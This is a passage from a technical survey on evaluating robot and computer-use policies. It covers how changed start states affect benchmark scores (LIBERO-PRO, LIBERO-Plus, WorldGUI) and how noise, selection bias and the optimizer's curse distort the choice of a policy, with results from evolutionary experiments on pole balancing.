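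The zero scores for changed tasks are less reliable than those for changed positions, because they depend on which instruction the policy received. LIBERO-PRO's code writes the new instruction inside the task's file, but the usual loader takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A developer who relies on that loader gives the policy the old instruction but scores it on the new task. In an outside re-evaluation that Singh and Kanjilal cite from an online issue thread, π0.5 had a success rate of 4 per cent with the file-name instruction and 26 per cent with the correct one. Its leaderboard score is 1 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each leaderboard entry used, and they did not rerun the outside test.

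The position result is better supported. In the same re-evaluation, π0.5 scored 27 per cent when objects exchanged places, compared with 21 per cent on the leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal themselves ran the official π0.5 model on the Object suite and got 19.5 per cent, close to the leaderboard's 17.

### Why LIBERO-Plus gives a different verdict

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, extended LIBERO in a similar way and published a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Their seven kinds of change cover the layout of objects, the arm's starting pose, the camera's viewpoint, the instruction, the lighting, the background and noise in the images. On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) puts the total for π0.5 at 85.7 per cent, far above its 53 on LIBERO-PRO. Both benchmarks also include OpenVLA and π0, whose success rates in per cent were:

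| Change to the start state or task | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, arm starts in another pose | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus, objects added or target moved | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus, mean over all changes | 15.6 | 53.6 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects exchange places | 0 | 0 |
| LIBERO-PRO, mean over all changes | 52 | 44 |

π0 looks fairly robust to a new layout on LIBERO-Plus and helpless on LIBERO-PRO because the two layouts change in different ways. Some of LIBERO-Plus's layout tasks only add unfamiliar objects and leave the target where it was. Fei and colleagues scored these separately and found that the additions barely affected π0 and four other models, whereas moving the target lowered success sharply. When they did move a target, they also kept it in the same relation to its neighbours, so that a bowl next to the cookie box stayed next to it. LIBERO-PRO's exchange can put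 the target where another object used to be, and an arm that repeats its old movement arrives at the wrong thing.

Fei and colleagues also changed the arm's starting pose, altering the joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, and leaving the objects alone. This was π0's worst result of the seven kinds of change, although the 50 demonstrations covered the objects' positions. An arm that starts in a different pose has to move differently to reach the same place. Results for the other models varied widely. In the initial analysis, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1 to 37.2 per cent, and a model called UniVLA fell from 95.2 to 50.3.

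Fei and colleagues' choice of tasks also affects the totals. They generated 14,000 candidates and discarded those that all or most of their test models solved, to prevent scores from bunching near 100 per cent. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but the totals can no longer be used to estimate how often a model succeeds over the original range of changes. All ten models scored 0.6 to 8.9 points lower on the final arm-pose and layout tasks than in the initial analysis.

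According to the leaderboard, OpenVLA succeeds in 81 per cent of Long-suite episodes with altered objects and 96 per cent with reworded instructions, but Wei and colleagues list only 53.7 per cent for it on the unaltered suite. The leaderboard entry may come from a stronger version of the model, since an altered test should not be so much easier than the original. OpenVLA's mean of 52 per cent on LIBERO-PRO is therefore a poor basis for comparing the benchmarks.

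Both benchmarks mostly change one thing at a time, and real start states can differ from training in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues tested whether the effects simply multiply. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the effects were independent, then

s₁₁ / s₀₀ = (s₁₀ / s₀₀) × (s₀₁ / s₀₀).

If the effects of two changes multiplied, one that halved the success rate and another that cut it by a fifth would together leave 40 per cent of the original rate. Researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs drawn from six kinds of change, including the arm's pose, with 2,000 trials for each pair. Success rates were consistently lower than this multiplication predicts, so results for single changes overstate performance from start states that combine them.

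Other groups' results on LIBERO-Plus confirm that a high LIBERO score is a weak guide to performance in altered scenes. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their own policies and tested them on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one attempt per task. Two of the policies, FastWAM and ImageWAM, also learn to generate future camera images. FastWAM scored 97.0 per cent on LIBERO and 55.3 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. ImageWAM scored lower on LIBERO, at 92.9 per cent, but higher on LIBERO-Plus, at 65.3 per cent.

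Policies of this general type can also overcome weakness to new arm poses. *ΔWAM* presents one that, after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, had a success rate of 96.2 per cent under changed arm poses and 87.8 per cent overall. Its gains over rivals were largest for arm poses, instructions and image noise. The paper concludes that the method alone does not solve large rearrangements of the scene.

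### Training on rearranged scenes

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 new demonstrations. They made these by replaying the recorded actions from LIBERO in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. The recorded actions still work when the camera, lighting or background changes, but they fail if the target has moved, so the new data contained no moved targets or new arm poses. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with unfamiliar camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with unfamiliar arm poses.

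Singh and Kanjilal of ragento.ai generated new demonstrations by moving the objects in human ones. They cut each human demonstration into phases such as approach, grasp and place, and recorded the gripper's path relative to the object it was handling. When they put that object somewhere else, they moved and rotated the path with it, joined the phases with new connecting movements, and ran the result in the simulator, keeping it if the task succeeded. They placed the objects and furniture at random in about 70 per cent of attempts and used smaller shifts in the rest. The final training set had 132,610 demonstrations, almost none of them in LIBERO's original layout.

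Their policy, RageVLA, also receives its information in a different form. A vision network trained on the simulator's labels turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, accurate to about 3 mm. The part that chooses the movements receives this list, the instruction, the arm's state, a compact encoding of the whole image and a summary of the wrist camera's view.

RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters and an average success rate of 72 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 3.3 billion and 53 per cent for π0.5. When positions and tasks are changed, RageVLA averages 55 per cent and π0.5 averages 11. The gap on changed tasks shrinks to 52 per cent against 26 if π0.5 gets the correct instruction, according to an outside re-evaluation. π0.5 does slightly better when objects exchange places in the Goal suite, succeeding in 38 per cent of episodes to RageVLA's 36. It does much better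 when colours and sizes are altered in the Long suite, with 92 per cent to RageVLA's 45. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary colours or textures when training RageVLA.

To check that the policy acts on the positions it receives, the researchers gave each object in the list another object's position, without changing the camera images. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent in LIBERO's original Object layouts. A policy that replayed a memorised path would have ignored the false positions and succeeded. Removing the list made no difference in the original layouts, but when objects had exchanged places, it cut success from 96.5 to 69 per cent. The policy evidently has other ways to find its target, but they work less well in a rearranged scene.

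Singh and Kanjilal also repeated the graded displacement test, with 200 episodes per distance and both policies in the same test program. The benchmark shifts the target along one of two table axes, x or y. Success rates in per cent were:

| Shift | π0.5, x | π0.5, y | RageVLA, x | RageVLA, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
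| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 86.5 | 49.5 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 44.5 | 26.0 |

Half of the start states at 35 cm are infeasible. Along x, the target begins beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along y, the files place the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth task will not load. The basket is also off the table in one task at 28 cm along y. Excluding the infeasible episodes raises RageVLA's success at 35 cm to 83 per cent along x and 52 per cent along y. π0.5 still fails every time, so infeasible starts explain part of RageVLA's decline but not π0.5's zero scores.

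Singh and Kanjilal compared two complete systems without testing the rearranged data or the object list alone, so the comparison can't show which matters more. They also report only one training run. The rearranged data changes what the benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, measures. They took no layouts from it, but placing objects at random can produce the exchanged positions that it tests. Those positions are new samples from RageVLA's broad training distribution but a shift away from π0.5's narrow one. The result is good evidence that training from a wider range of start states can prevent this failure, at least in simulation and with objects the vision network can already recognize.

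### Computer-use agents that begin partway through a task

Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard can also meet unfamiliar start states, for example when a user asks for help after leaving a job half finished or the wrong menu open. Common benchmarks such as OSWorld start each task from one standard state. In *WorldGUI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) created 500 variants of 111 tasks in ten desktop and web applications, keeping the goals the same but changing the starting points. A short script performs actions in the application before the agent takes over, and annotators checked that every variant could still be solved.

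The best agent in the May 2026 version of the paper was the researchers' own, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It solved 68 per cent of the standard tasks and 41 per cent of the variants, calculated from its results for each type of software. Four experienced people solved about 92 per cent of the standard tasks and about 84 per cent of the variants. The variants were somewhat harder for people too, but that accounts for only a small part of the agent's drop.

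The agent's success rate was lowest, at 34 per cent, when the script had left the application somewhere unrelated to the task and the agent needed extra steps to get back. With small changes, such as another open tab, the rate was 43 per cent. When the script had already done part of the task, the agent succeeded in 52 per cent of cases, still below its rate on the standard tasks, although less work remained. Zhao and colleagues explain how this partial progress can cause a failure. If a menu is already open and the agent clicks on it as planned, the menu closes.

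Their agent has a module that compares each planned step with the screen and decides whether to carry it out, skip it or rewrite it. In a test with an older model, GPT-4o, removing this module lowered overall success from 26.0 to 19.8 per cent. In office applications, success fell from 42.2 to 31.1 per cent on the standard tasks and from 24.3 to 19.3 per cent on the variants, so the module also helped from familiar starting points.

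## How noise and bias in scores mislead selection

Developers use success rates like those of the robot and computer-use agents to decide which policy to keep. Each rate comes from a limited number of episodes, so it partly reflects luck, and choosing the policy with the highest rate tends to select for luck as well as skill. The amount of luck depends partly on how the tester spreads the episodes over start states. The test setup can also systematically favour some policies.

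### Luck between start states and luck within one

Suppose a tester draws m start states and runs k episodes from each. Let q be the probability that the policy succeeds from a given start state. Two quantities determine how much the score would vary if the tester repeated the whole test. B is the variance of q between start states, which is large if the policy nearly always succeeds from some and nearly always fails from others. W is the average of q(1 − q) over start states, which is the variance of a single result when the start stays the same. The variance of the score is then

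B/m + W/(mk).

The first term comes from the random choice of the m start states, and running more episodes from the same states does not reduce it. The second term comes from chance events within episodes and shrinks as the total number of episodes, mk, grows.

For example, an evaluation might run 100 episodes, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.05. Because B and W always add up to J(1 − J), these values fit a policy that succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. With 100 start states used once each, the variance is 0.20/100 = 0.002. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.045, and measures the typical distance between the score and true performance. With ten start states used ten times each, the variance is 0.015 + 0.0005 = 0.0155 and the standard error is about 0.124. Thirteen episodes from thirteen different start states would be just as precise. Even unlimited repeats from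 the same ten start states would leave a standard error of about 0.122.

These values are realistic for a physical robot. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, testers ran two shirt-folding policies five times each from the same five start states. Policy 1 succeeded in 18 of 25 episodes and policy 2 in 20. Both succeeded every time from three of the starts. From the other two, policy 1 succeeded in 3 of 10 episodes and policy 2 in 5. Policy 1's results put B at 0.12 to 0.15 and W at 0.05 to 0.08, depending on how its three successes were split between those two starts. Five start states give only a rough estimate, but most of the variance is between start states.

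Running several episodes from each start state makes sense when a new start state takes a lot of effort to arrange. If arranging one takes c times as much effort as running an episode, the most efficient number of episodes per start is close to the square root of cW/B. With the values above, two episodes per start are more efficient than one only if c is more than 6. Repeated episodes also show whether a policy fails occasionally from every start or always from the same ones, which a single episode per start can't show.

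### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, each with a true success rate of 70 per cent, and scores each on 20 independent episodes. The expected score is 14 successes for every candidate, so each individual score is unbiased. But the highest score is biased upward, because the developer selects it for being high.

Let F(x) be the probability that one candidate gets x successes or fewer. Since the episodes are independent, all 100 candidates get x or fewer with probability F(x)^100. The expected number of successes for the best candidate is therefore

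the sum of 1 − F(x)^100, for x from 0 to 19.

Each candidate has a 99.24 per cent chance of 18 or fewer successes, but the chance that all 100 candidates score that low is just under one half, so at least one will probably get 19 or 20. The expected best score is 18.6 successes out of 20, or about 0.93. All the candidates have the same true success rate of 0.70, so the selection bias is 0.23.

The same calculation for other numbers gives these expected best scores, where true performance is always 0.70:

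| Candidates | 20 episodes each | 100 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

A good approximation for equal candidates is

selection bias ≈ c × √(J(1 − J)/n),

where n is the number of episodes per candidate and c is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are candidates. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, c is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. (With 20 episodes the approximation comes out too high, since no score can exceed 1.) The bias thus grows slowly with the number of candidates and halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But an evolutionary run or a long series of checkpoints can easily supply thousands of candidates, and developers often save time by giving each one only a few episodes.

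### The optimizer's curse

Even when candidates differ in quality, as they usually do, the winner's score is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They studied business and engineering decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, and showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased.

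The argument is short. Call the winner w and the candidate with the highest true performance b. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, and its true performance is at most as high as b's. Therefore

score(w) − J(w) ≥ score(b) − J(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because b is the best candidate regardless of its score. The left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if luck ever affects the choice.

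Real differences between candidates reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced and whose estimates each had an error with a standard deviation of 1. Their original figures were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction in which the overstatement shrinks more slowly:

| Spacing between true values | Overstatement, original | Overstatement, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
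|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

For policies that succeed about 70 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of a 20-episode score is about 10 percentage points. If three policies have true success rates of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, each is one standard deviation from the next. A developer who picks the highest scorer will choose the wrong policy about a quarter of the time, and the winner's score will be about 5 points too high on average. With 80 episodes per policy, the gaps grow to two standard deviations, the developer picks wrongly 8 per cent of the time, and the overstatement falls to about 1 point.

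Noise also lowers the true performance of the policy the developer ends up with. Suppose the true success rates of 100 candidates are normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of them would typically have a true rate of 0.63. Under a normal approximation, the candidate with the highest score would on average have:

| Episodes per candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true performance |
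|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With 25 episodes, the developer sees a lead of 0.28 over the average candidate, but only 0.06 of it is real. The real share of the lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of true performance and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Here, that share is one fifth.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that multiplies each candidate's lead over the average by this share, pulling the score towards the average. If every candidate had the same number of episodes, this corrects the winner's score without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when the numbers differ. In the population above, a candidate that succeeded in 60 per cent of 25 episodes has a corrected score of 0.52, while one that succeeded in 57.5 per cent of 400 episodes has 0.56 and is the better choice. The correction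 depends on a good estimate of how much the candidates truly differ, which the developer must get from the same noisy scores or from earlier experience.

### Why start-state luck is not ordinary noise

These calculations treat luck as the same for every candidate, like the error of an imprecise scale. But start-state luck depends on the candidate. Pagliuca and Nolfi add that measurement error is usually symmetric with a mean of zero, whereas the effect of varying start states tends to be skewed with a non-zero mean. That non-zero mean must be relative to one standard start, since varied starts usually lower the return. Relative to J, the average return over the start distribution, the mean effect is zero by definition.

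Pole balancing illustrates the skew. A controller might earn a full return of 1 from 95 per cent of start states but drop a pole almost at once from the other 5 per cent, where it earns 0.05. Its true performance is about 0.95. A test from ten random starts has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the bad ones and giving a perfect score of 1. Even one bad start lowers the score to about 0.9. Most scores are therefore slightly too high, and a minority are much too low. A perfect score also can't distinguish this controller from one that never fails.

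For weak controllers, the skew is in the opposite direction. If a controller succeeds from only a tenth of start states, most small tests will score it zero and a few will score it far too high. In a population of 100 such controllers, each tested from five start states, at least one will more likely than not succeed three or more times. Early in evolution, when nearly all candidates are weak, selection can reward little except lucky start states.

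Because which start states are lucky depends on the candidate, some remedies for noisy measurements don't carry over directly. For example, evolutionary researchers sometimes run fewer episodes by giving a candidate the score of a similar one. When the noise is measurement error, this amounts to averaging. But two similar controllers may fail from different start states, in which case one controller's score doesn't describe the other.

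### Shared and separate start states

When each candidate draws its own start states, those that draw easy ones get an unfair advantage. In the shirt-folding example, suppose a tester had run policy 1 only from two of the easy starts and policy 2 only from the two hard ones. Policy 1 would have scored 100 per cent and policy 2 would have scored 50, although policy 2 did slightly better on the full set. If the starts had been swapped, policy 2 would have scored 100 and policy 1 would have scored 30.

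Scoring all candidates from the same start states removes this inequality. To see what remains, write the return of candidate i from start state s as

J(i) + D(s) + I(i, s) + chance,

where D(s) is how much easier s is than the average start for candidates in general, and I(i, s) is how much it suits candidate i beyond that. When every candidate faces the same starts, D adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking. The terms I and chance still can.

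Testing candidates on the same start states reduces ranking error only to the extent that the same starts are hard for all of them. Suppose episode scores have a variance of 0.20, of which 0.10 comes from difficulty common to all candidates, 0.05 from how well each candidate suits particular starts, and 0.05 from chance. If each candidate is tested on its own 20 start states, the standard error that affects the ranking is 0.100 per score. Using the same 20 states for every candidate reduces it to 0.071, as would running twice as many episodes on separate states.

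Selection bias remains when candidates share start states, because the argument for the optimizer's curse does not depend on candidates having separate ones. The bias now comes mainly from I, so the winner tends to be a candidate that happens to suit the chosen starts.

For example, suppose one cart controller always recovers from a left tilt but recovers from a right tilt only half the time, while another recovers from either tilt in 80 per cent of episodes. If both tilts are equally common, their true success rates are 75 and 80 per cent. But about one in six random sets of ten start states contains seven or more left tilts, and on such a set the first controller has the higher expected score. Running more episodes from the same ten starts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If the set stays fixed during evolution, the same bias affects selection in every generation,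 which is why Pagliuca and Nolfi redraw the set as evolution proceeds.

In theoretical work, it can make no difference whether candidates are scored on the same sample or on separate ones. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, model evolution as a series of rounds in which mutants of the current candidate compete on a random sample of examples. They assume that all competitors share one sample but note that separate samples would leave their results unchanged. Their results allow the sample to grow with the difficulty of the problem until every score is close to true performance. The choice between shared and separate samples matters when each candidate gets 10 or 20 episodes, which are too few to make every score that accurate.

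### Re-scoring the parent and retesting the winner

Many evolutionary algorithms let a good parent survive unchanged into the next generation. To save episodes, a programmer might store the parent's old score and test only the offspring. But the stored score is probably inflated, because the parent survived by scoring well.

Suppose a parent with a true success rate of 70 per cent happened to succeed in 19 of 20 episodes. A child with a true rate of 80 per cent has only a 7 per cent chance of doing at least as well. If the parent is also tested on 20 new episodes, the child scores higher about 70 per cent of the time. If the parent keeps its stored score, a lucky parent can block better offspring for many generations, and any candidate that replaces it was probably even luckier. Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore require unchanged candidates to be tested again. Kanade and colleagues build the same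 rule into their model, where the current candidate is tested again in every round and a mutant counts as beneficial only if it outscores the current candidate by a set margin.

Averaging the new result with the stored one reduces the inflation but does not remove it. Re-scoring can also make a good parent lose its place through one unlucky set of episodes. With 20 episodes each, a parent with a true success rate of 80 per cent scores below a child whose true rate is 70 per cent in nearly one test out of five. Protecting a good parent from this requires more episodes rather than reliance on its old score.

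The final winner needs a fresh test for the same reason, even if the developer chose it by retesting a shortlist, because the retest was itself used for selection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which concerns policies learned from recorded data, notes that such corrections fix the estimate but can't supply a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective.

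### Selection that sees only comparisons

A selection procedure that receives less information about its test data is less able to fit them. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) bases a guarantee on this principle. Its method, BBoxER, adjusts a small part of a trained language model by evolutionary search. At each step, it compares versions of the model on the whole training set and passes only the outcome to the search, such as which of two versions did better.

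If each comparison has two possible outcomes, then b comparisons can produce at most 2^b different sequences of outcomes. With the algorithm's random seed fixed, each sequence leads to one final model. The search can therefore end in at most 2^b models, however many parameters it adjusts. For any one model fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average loss on s independent examples differs from its true loss by ε or more, when losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding up that chance over all the possible final models gives

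P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × 2^b × exp(−2sε²).

This is the same reasoning as for the best of many scores, with 2^b candidates. It doesn't depend on what the examples are, so it also applies to a policy selected by comparisons on s independently drawn start states, with one episode from each. Full scores would reveal more, since a score out of 20 has 21 possible values and can carry over four times as much information as a yes-or-no comparison.

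Solving for b gives the number of comparisons the guarantee allows at a chosen confidence level. Labiad and colleagues calculated a limit of 100 to 150 comparisons for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training examples. With 150 comparisons, the formula guarantees a gap below about 8.5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is far lower for smaller samples. For a gap below 10 points, it is 23 comparisons with 1,000 start states and zero with 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary evolutionary run, which makes thousands of comparisons on a small fixed set.

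The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so exceeding the limit does not mean the model will overfit. In the experiments, performance on new problems often kept improving beyond the limit. When the search adjusted the normalisation layers of three models, 150 comparisons raised test accuracy by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.9 points, and 300 comparisons raised it by 1.7, 1.3 and 3.6. The guaranteed margin of 8.5 points is much wider than any of these gains, so the evidence that the models improved comes from the separate test set.

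The search can make more comparisons under the same guarantee if it runs several times in parallel and keeps the best result. Three separate runs of b comparisons each can end in any of about 3 × 2^b models, whereas one run of 3b comparisons can end in any of 2^(3b). Labiad and colleagues estimate that three runs allow about three times as many comparisons in total as one run.

### A bias that favoured earlier policies

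Running more episodes from new start states reduces all of the errors described so far, but not a systematic bias, which shifts the score in the same direction in every episode.

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a controller to swing up and balance a single pole on a physical cart. The pole starts out hanging down. They trained the controller from scratch five times, for 500 episodes each time. After every training episode, the computer updated the network and then ran one test episode of up to 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The score was the average cost per step, with lower costs for a centred cart and an upright pole.

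The apparatus was reset between episodes only if the cart had hit the end of its track, so each test began wherever the training episode had left the cart and pole. The pole kept swinging while the network updated. Each update used all the data collected so far, so updates took longer as training went on, and the pole lost more energy before each test. A swinging pole is probably easier to get upright, so early policies tended to start from easier states than later ones. Between about episode 120 and episode 200, test costs rose slightly in all five training runs, and Lange and colleagues traced the rise to the longer updates. The policies with the lowest costs came from episodes 74 to 108.

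They then retested five policies from one of the training runs. Each got five longer episodes, of up to four minutes, from random positions with little or no energy in the pole. The policy from episode 74 had won the original comparison:

| Policy from episode | Steps until the pole stayed within 10° of upright | Average tilt while balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 74, original test | 59 | 1.60° |
| 74, retest | 75.6 | 1.68° |
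| 105, retest | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| 134, retest | 71.4 | 1.24° |
| 160, retest | 91.0 | 1.23° |
| 206, retest | 77.8 | 1.27° |

The policy from episode 105 had looked fine in its single test but let the pole fall in several of the new episodes. Lange and colleagues chose the policy from episode 134, which was clearly steadier at balancing, though its advantage in swinging up was small compared with the variation between episodes. The winning policy's swing-up time got much worse in the retest, while its average tilt hardly changed, as one would expect if the start state mainly affected the swing-up. Part of that worsening is selection bias, since the policy won based on one episode, and the retest can't separate this bias from the effect of the delay.

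Running more tests on the original schedule would not have removed the trend, because later policies would still have been tested on a pole with less energy. Waiting for the pole to hang still before each test would have removed it but slowed the experiment. Start states also made some later policies look worse than they were. After episode 200, several tests showed sudden high costs, mostly when the cart had started near the end of the track. When Lange and colleagues retested the same policies from random starts, they did about as well as neighbouring policies.

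### When the laboratory changes

In the shirt-folding study, the testers matched the visible start states between policies, which let them notice an unexpected bias. After the laboratory was reorganised, they reran policy 1 from four of its five start states, twice from each. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes from those four states, but now it failed in all eight.

An unlucky choice of start states can't explain the drop, because the starts were the same. Chance within episodes is also unlikely to explain it, because from two of the four starts, the policy had succeeded in all ten earlier episodes and then failed in all four later episodes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* treats the result as a suspected shift in conditions but does not identify what changed. Lighting, the background and the camera's position are all part of the full start state, and an image overlay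 that lines up the shirt does not control them.

If the testers had run policy 1 before the reorganisation and policy 2 only afterwards, they might have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a difference between the policies. The study recommends alternating between policies within a single session, so that any change in conditions affects all of them, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. These steps make the comparison fair, but they do not make either score valid in other conditions, so a policy that wins in one session may still fail after the furniture is moved.

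A fresh test set does not reveal a bias that it shares with the selection set. The problem also arises when a developer uses a predictive model's estimates in place of real episodes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers a strict version of this procedure, in which the developer chooses a policy using one model and evaluates it using another, trained on separate data. The evaluation can still be biased, because it depends on the second model's errors for the actions that the chosen policy takes. New data of the same kind do not remove those errors, but running the policy from new start states measures its performance without relying on the model.

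## How many start states to use during selection, and when to change them

Testing each candidate from more start states makes its score more precise. But with a fixed budget of episodes, doubling the number of start states per candidate halves the number of candidates a developer can try. In an evolutionary run, the developer must also decide whether to keep the same start states throughout or replace them from time to time.

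### Precision against the number of candidates

Suppose a developer can spend 10,000 episodes on choosing one policy, and the candidates' true success rates are normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under a normal approximation, the candidate with the highest score would on average have:

| Episodes per candidate | Candidates | Winner's true performance |
|---|---|---|
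| 10 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.57 |

If the developer tests 1,000 candidates for 10 episodes each, some of the policies will be excellent, but the developer can't recognise them. Testing ten candidates for 1,000 episodes each usually lets the developer recognise the best one, but it is seldom exceptional. The result hardly changes between 100 and 400 episodes per candidate, so a rough choice is good enough.

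An evolutionary algorithm selects the best-scoring candidates in every generation and builds the next generation from them. Later generations can correct a bad selection, and scoring each candidate on fewer episodes allows more generations with the same compute. Both effects favour using fewer episodes per candidate than a single selection would need.

### Replacing the start states every few generations

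Pagliuca and Nolfi measured both effects on their version of the double-pole task. Their program draws a table of start states, with one set of the six numbers for each episode. Every candidate in a generation runs from the same table, and the program draws a new one after a chosen number of generations. A controller that suits only the current start states may win for a while, but its descendants tend to lose once the table changes.

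The program also retests each generation's best candidate from 500 other start states, which stay the same throughout the run. The controller with the highest retest score becomes the result of the run. Pagliuca and Nolfi found that the best controller sometimes appeared in the middle of a run or even near the beginning, so retesting only the last generation would take less computation but could miss it.

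They compared five algorithms. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) and two natural evolution strategies, xNES and sNES, maintain a probability distribution over the network's weights, draw candidates from it, and shift it towards those that scored well. The other two keep individual networks. In SSS (stochastic steady state), each parent produces one mutated offspring, and the better half of all parents and offspring survives. NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) starts from minimal networks and adds neurons and connections.

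Each run had 32 million episodes, including the retests, and each candidate was scored on 20. The table gives the mean retest score over 40 runs, as a fraction of the 1,000 steps:

| Start states change | SSS | CMA-ES | xNES | sNES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.043 | 0.364 | 0.521 | 0.325 | 0.174 |
| Every 100 generations | 0.269 | 0.510 | 0.536 | 0.376 | 0.191 |
| Every 50 | 0.313 | 0.549 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.194 |
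| Every 25 | 0.332 | 0.571 | 0.555 | 0.384 | 0.174 |
| Every 10 | 0.335 | 0.570 | 0.552 | 0.442 | 0.165 |
| Every generation | 0.151 | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.166 |

Changing the start states improved every algorithm except NEAT without using more episodes, and SSS improved the most. A parent that happens to suit a fixed table of 20 start states can survive indefinitely, but changing the table every generation can eliminate a good parent. SSS did best when the table changed every 10 to 25 generations.

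A moderate rate may also help for another reason. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi report in *Moderate Environmental Variation Across Generations Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* that it maximises the retention of mutations that alter the agents' behaviour, which makes better solutions easier to find.

xNES did best with new start states every generation, although that result did not differ significantly from changing them every 10, 25 or 50. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that algorithms which adjust a distribution gradually combine information from several generations, so they average over more start states than any one table contains. These algorithms may also favour networks that tolerate small changes to their weights, and such networks may cope better with varied starts. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

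Neither explanation accounts for the difference between xNES and CMA-ES, which work in similar ways. One possible cause is the step size, which controls how widely CMA-ES spreads its candidates. CMA-ES reduces the step size when successive moves point in conflicting directions, and using new start states in every generation could cause such conflicts even when the search is still far from a good controller.

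NEAT never scored above 0.194. The other algorithms found their best controllers mostly in the final phases of their runs, but NEAT did not, which suggests that something other than the choice of start states limited its performance. Pagliuca and Nolfi used the parameter values that NEAT's inventors recommend and did not tune them for this task. SSS also did badly here, although Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi had ranked it among the best methods on easier versions of pole balancing in *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* (2018).

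### The number of episodes per candidate

In a second experiment, Pagliuca and Nolfi changed the start states every generation and varied the number of episodes per candidate:

| Episodes per candidate | SSS | CMA-ES | xNES | sNES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.413 | 0.508 | 0.421 | 0.153 |
| 20 | 0.151 | 0.455 | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.166 |
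| 50 | 0.123 | 0.477 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.507 | 0.138 |
| 200 | 0.085 | 0.504 | 0.600 | 0.484 | 0.120 |
| 500 | 0.082 | 0.441 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.412 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.064 |

xNES worked best with 50 to 200 episodes. With only one episode, the whole generation is tested from a single start state, so selection favors whatever happens to work there. Using 1,000 episodes makes the ranking accurate, but the run then has far fewer generations.

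Retests also count towards the budget, which affects this comparison. CMA-ES's default formula would give about 17 candidates per generation for a network of this size. At one episode per candidate, each generation uses 17 episodes for the candidates and 500 for the retest, so retesting uses about 97 per cent of the budget. The run still has about 62,000 generations, compared with about 1,800 at 1,000 episodes per candidate. The poor results at one episode therefore did not come from too few generations, although retesting less often would have allowed many more.

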